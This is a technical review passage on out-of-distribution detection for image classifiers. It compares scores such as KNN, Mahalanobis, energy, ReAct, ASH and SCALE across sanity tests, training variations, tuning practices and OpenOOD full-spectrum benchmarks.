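Distance scores that do well on photographs often fail these tests. The Mahalanobis score, RMDS and ViM each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. On the ConvNeXt-B without pretraining, the Mahalanobis score accepted every black, white and grey image.

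KNN was much more reliable on the study's nine pretrained transformers. It passed all 17 tests on seven of them and failed two tests on each of the other networks, which were versions of DeiT3, a vision transformer with a different training procedure. It accepted at most 20.2% of the images in any test, and it rejected all the Gaussian noise on all nine.

Normalisation may explain part of the difference between KNN and the Mahalanobis score. A third distance score, the cosine between an image's features and the nearest class mean, also does not depend on the length of the feature vector. On the ConvNeXt-B without pretraining, it accepted none of the black, white or grey images but 27.5% of the horizontally striped ones.

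These tests are also relevant to DICE and ReAct, whose parameters were chosen with Gaussian noise. On seven of the nine transformers, the plain energy score already rejected all the noise. On those networks, FPR95 on noise can reveal that a setting makes detection worse, but not which setting improves it. Noise was surprisingly hard to reject on the version of DeiT3 that takes higher-resolution images, where the energy score accepted about 73% of the noise images and ReAct about 36%.

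### Small changes to the experiment

*Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* (Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, 2023) tests how much results depend on experimental details that papers often treat as minor. It changes one detail at a time and compares seven scores: KNN, Mahalanobis, MSP, the largest logit, energy and two versions of the local outlier factor.

The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest FPR95 for ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Szyc and colleagues report the share of OOD images rejected, which is 100% minus FPR95, so the difference is the same under either measure.

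| What changed | KNN, house numbers | Energy, house numbers | KNN, CIFAR-100 | Energy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection of OOD images | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Random seed for training | 46.7 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 4.2 |
| Split into training and test images | 24.5 | 16.9 | 20.0 | 2.5 |
| Variant of the network | 21.6 | 21.9 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| Augmentation of training images | 51.1 | 58.5 | 33.0 | 25.0 |

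Changing the random seed, which sets the initial weights and other random choices in training, hardly affected classification accuracy (standard deviation 0.27 points), but it moved KNN between second and last place at detecting house numbers. The best method for detecting house numbers also changed with the network variant. It was the Mahalanobis score on the first variant, KNN on the second and a version of the local outlier factor on the third.

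Rankings were steadier when CIFAR-100 was the OOD set. The energy score and the largest logit ranked in the top two with every seed, and KNN ranked fourth or lower. A single run can therefore be enough to identify the best scores on one OOD set but provide very little information about the ranking on another.

Augmentation means altering training images, for example by cropping them or changing their colours, to make the training data more varied. It also changed whether KNN or energy ranked higher on images of house numbers.

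| Augmentation | Accuracy | KNN FPR95 | Energy FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 74.9% | 84.3% |
| Rotation, shifting and similar changes | 94.8% | 48.8% | 44.5% |
| Blanking out rectangles | 89.3% | 99.9% | 68.1% |
| Changing colours | 88.0% | 58.7% | 77.0% |
| Cropping and padding | 94.0% | 52.2% | 37.8% |
| Blending pairs of images (MixUp) | 89.4% | 67.4% | 96.3% |

KNN and energy each perform better in three comparisons. These comparisons are more confounded than those with different seeds, because augmentation also changed accuracy by up to 11 points.

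KNN is stable in some setups. In Zhang and colleagues' three training runs on CIFAR-10, its AUROC had standard deviations of only 0.20 points on near-OOD sets and 0.14 on far-OOD sets, the smallest of the post-hoc detectors they tested. ASH's were 1.04 and 2.58. Three runs may be too few to include an unusual one, and averaging over several OOD sets hides variation on any single set. Their networks were also more accurate, at 95.1% compared with 92.7% in the test with different seeds. KNN's lead on OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 benchmark is therefore reliable for that training procedure, but networks trained in other ways may give a different result.

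Szyc and colleagues did not test DICE, ReAct, ASH or SCALE. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence on ReAct and ASH by comparing ordinary ImageNet training with six kinds of augmentation. ReAct had a higher near-OOD AUROC than MSP in all seven cases, and ASH beat ReAct in six. However, augmentation affected the detectors differently. The augmentation method AugMix raised ASH's AUROC from 78.17% to 82.16% but MSP's only from 76.02% to 77.49%. On ImageNet-200, another method, RegMixup, improved MSP by 0.8 points and worsened ASH by 3.0.

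### Tuning on outliers

Zhang and colleagues object to papers that choose a detector's parameters on the same OOD images they use for testing. This tuning uses information about the unknown images that a user would not have, so the results are too optimistic. They cite the paper that introduced the Mahalanobis score as an example.

The methods in this comparison got their parameters in different ways:

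| Method | Parameter | How its developers chose or reported it |
|---|---|---|
| DICE | Share of weights to remove | Gaussian noise |
| ReAct | Percentile for the cap | Gaussian noise |
| KNN | Number of neighbours k | A validation procedure from earlier work |
| ASH | Percentile within each image | A separate best value for each dataset and version |
| SCALE | Percentile within each image | OpenOOD's validation images, which include real OOD images |

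SCALE's developers therefore had more information about realistic OOD images than DICE's did. This matters most for methods whose results change sharply with the parameter. DICE would gain little from the extra information on the ResNet-50 that Sun and Li tested, because its FPR95 there is almost the same for any p between 0.3 and 0.7.

OpenOOD avoids such differences by tuning every method on its separate validation images. The OOD validation images are 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 categories for CIFAR and 1,763 OpenImage-O images for ImageNet. For CIFAR, the ID validation images are 1,000 images from the original test set.

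The OOD validation images share no categories with the OOD test sets, but they come from the same collections as some of them. The remaining Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O images are used as test sets, so a parameter may be tuned to the style of a collection that appears again in the test. Results from Szyc and colleagues suggest that sharing a source matters more than reusing individual images. Their results hardly changed when they drew a different random sample from the same OOD set, so most of the benefit of tuning on test outliers probably comes from using the same kind of image.

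### Accepting altered pictures of known classes

A detector should also accept altered pictures of known classes, and OpenOOD's full-spectrum test adds such pictures to the ID test images. The added pictures include 10,000 corrupted ones, spread evenly over 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity.

Zhang and colleagues tabulate full-spectrum results on ImageNet for MSP, GradNorm and SHE, which compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class. The full-spectrum test adds about 50,000 pictures to the 45,000 ordinary ID ones. AUROC is an average over ID images, so we can calculate it for the added pictures alone.

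| Detector | Near-OOD AUROC, ordinary pictures | Full-spectrum | Added pictures alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02% | 60.79% | 47% |
| GradNorm | 72.96% | 62.70% | 53% |
| SHE | 73.78% | 61.21% | 50% |

MSP, GradNorm and SHE are all close to chance at telling altered pictures of known classes from near-OOD images. For far-OOD images, the same calculation gives 61% for MSP, 77% for GradNorm and 76% for SHE. MSP's lower score suggests that features can still help to recognise an altered object when the classifier's probabilities don't.

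The table has no results for DICE, KNN, ReAct or ASH. SHE is the closest of the three to KNN because it also compares features with those of training images. But it uses one pattern per class instead of individual neighbours, so its result is only a rough guide to KNN's.

The clearest figure for feature-shaping methods comes from the *AdaSCALE* experiments, where SCALE lost 28 points of near-OOD AUROC. This is almost twice MSP's loss, though the two results come from differently trained ResNet-50s. SCALE's lead on ordinary ImageNet pictures may therefore disappear in applications where lighting, image quality or style changes.

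Changing how the classifier is trained can reduce the problem. MOS, which trains the classifier with classes arranged in groups, had the smallest drop in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, from 72.85% to 66.17%. SHE reached 69.66% on a network trained with AugMix, 8.45 points more than with ordinary training. This is the best full-spectrum near-OOD result Zhang and colleagues report for ImageNet.
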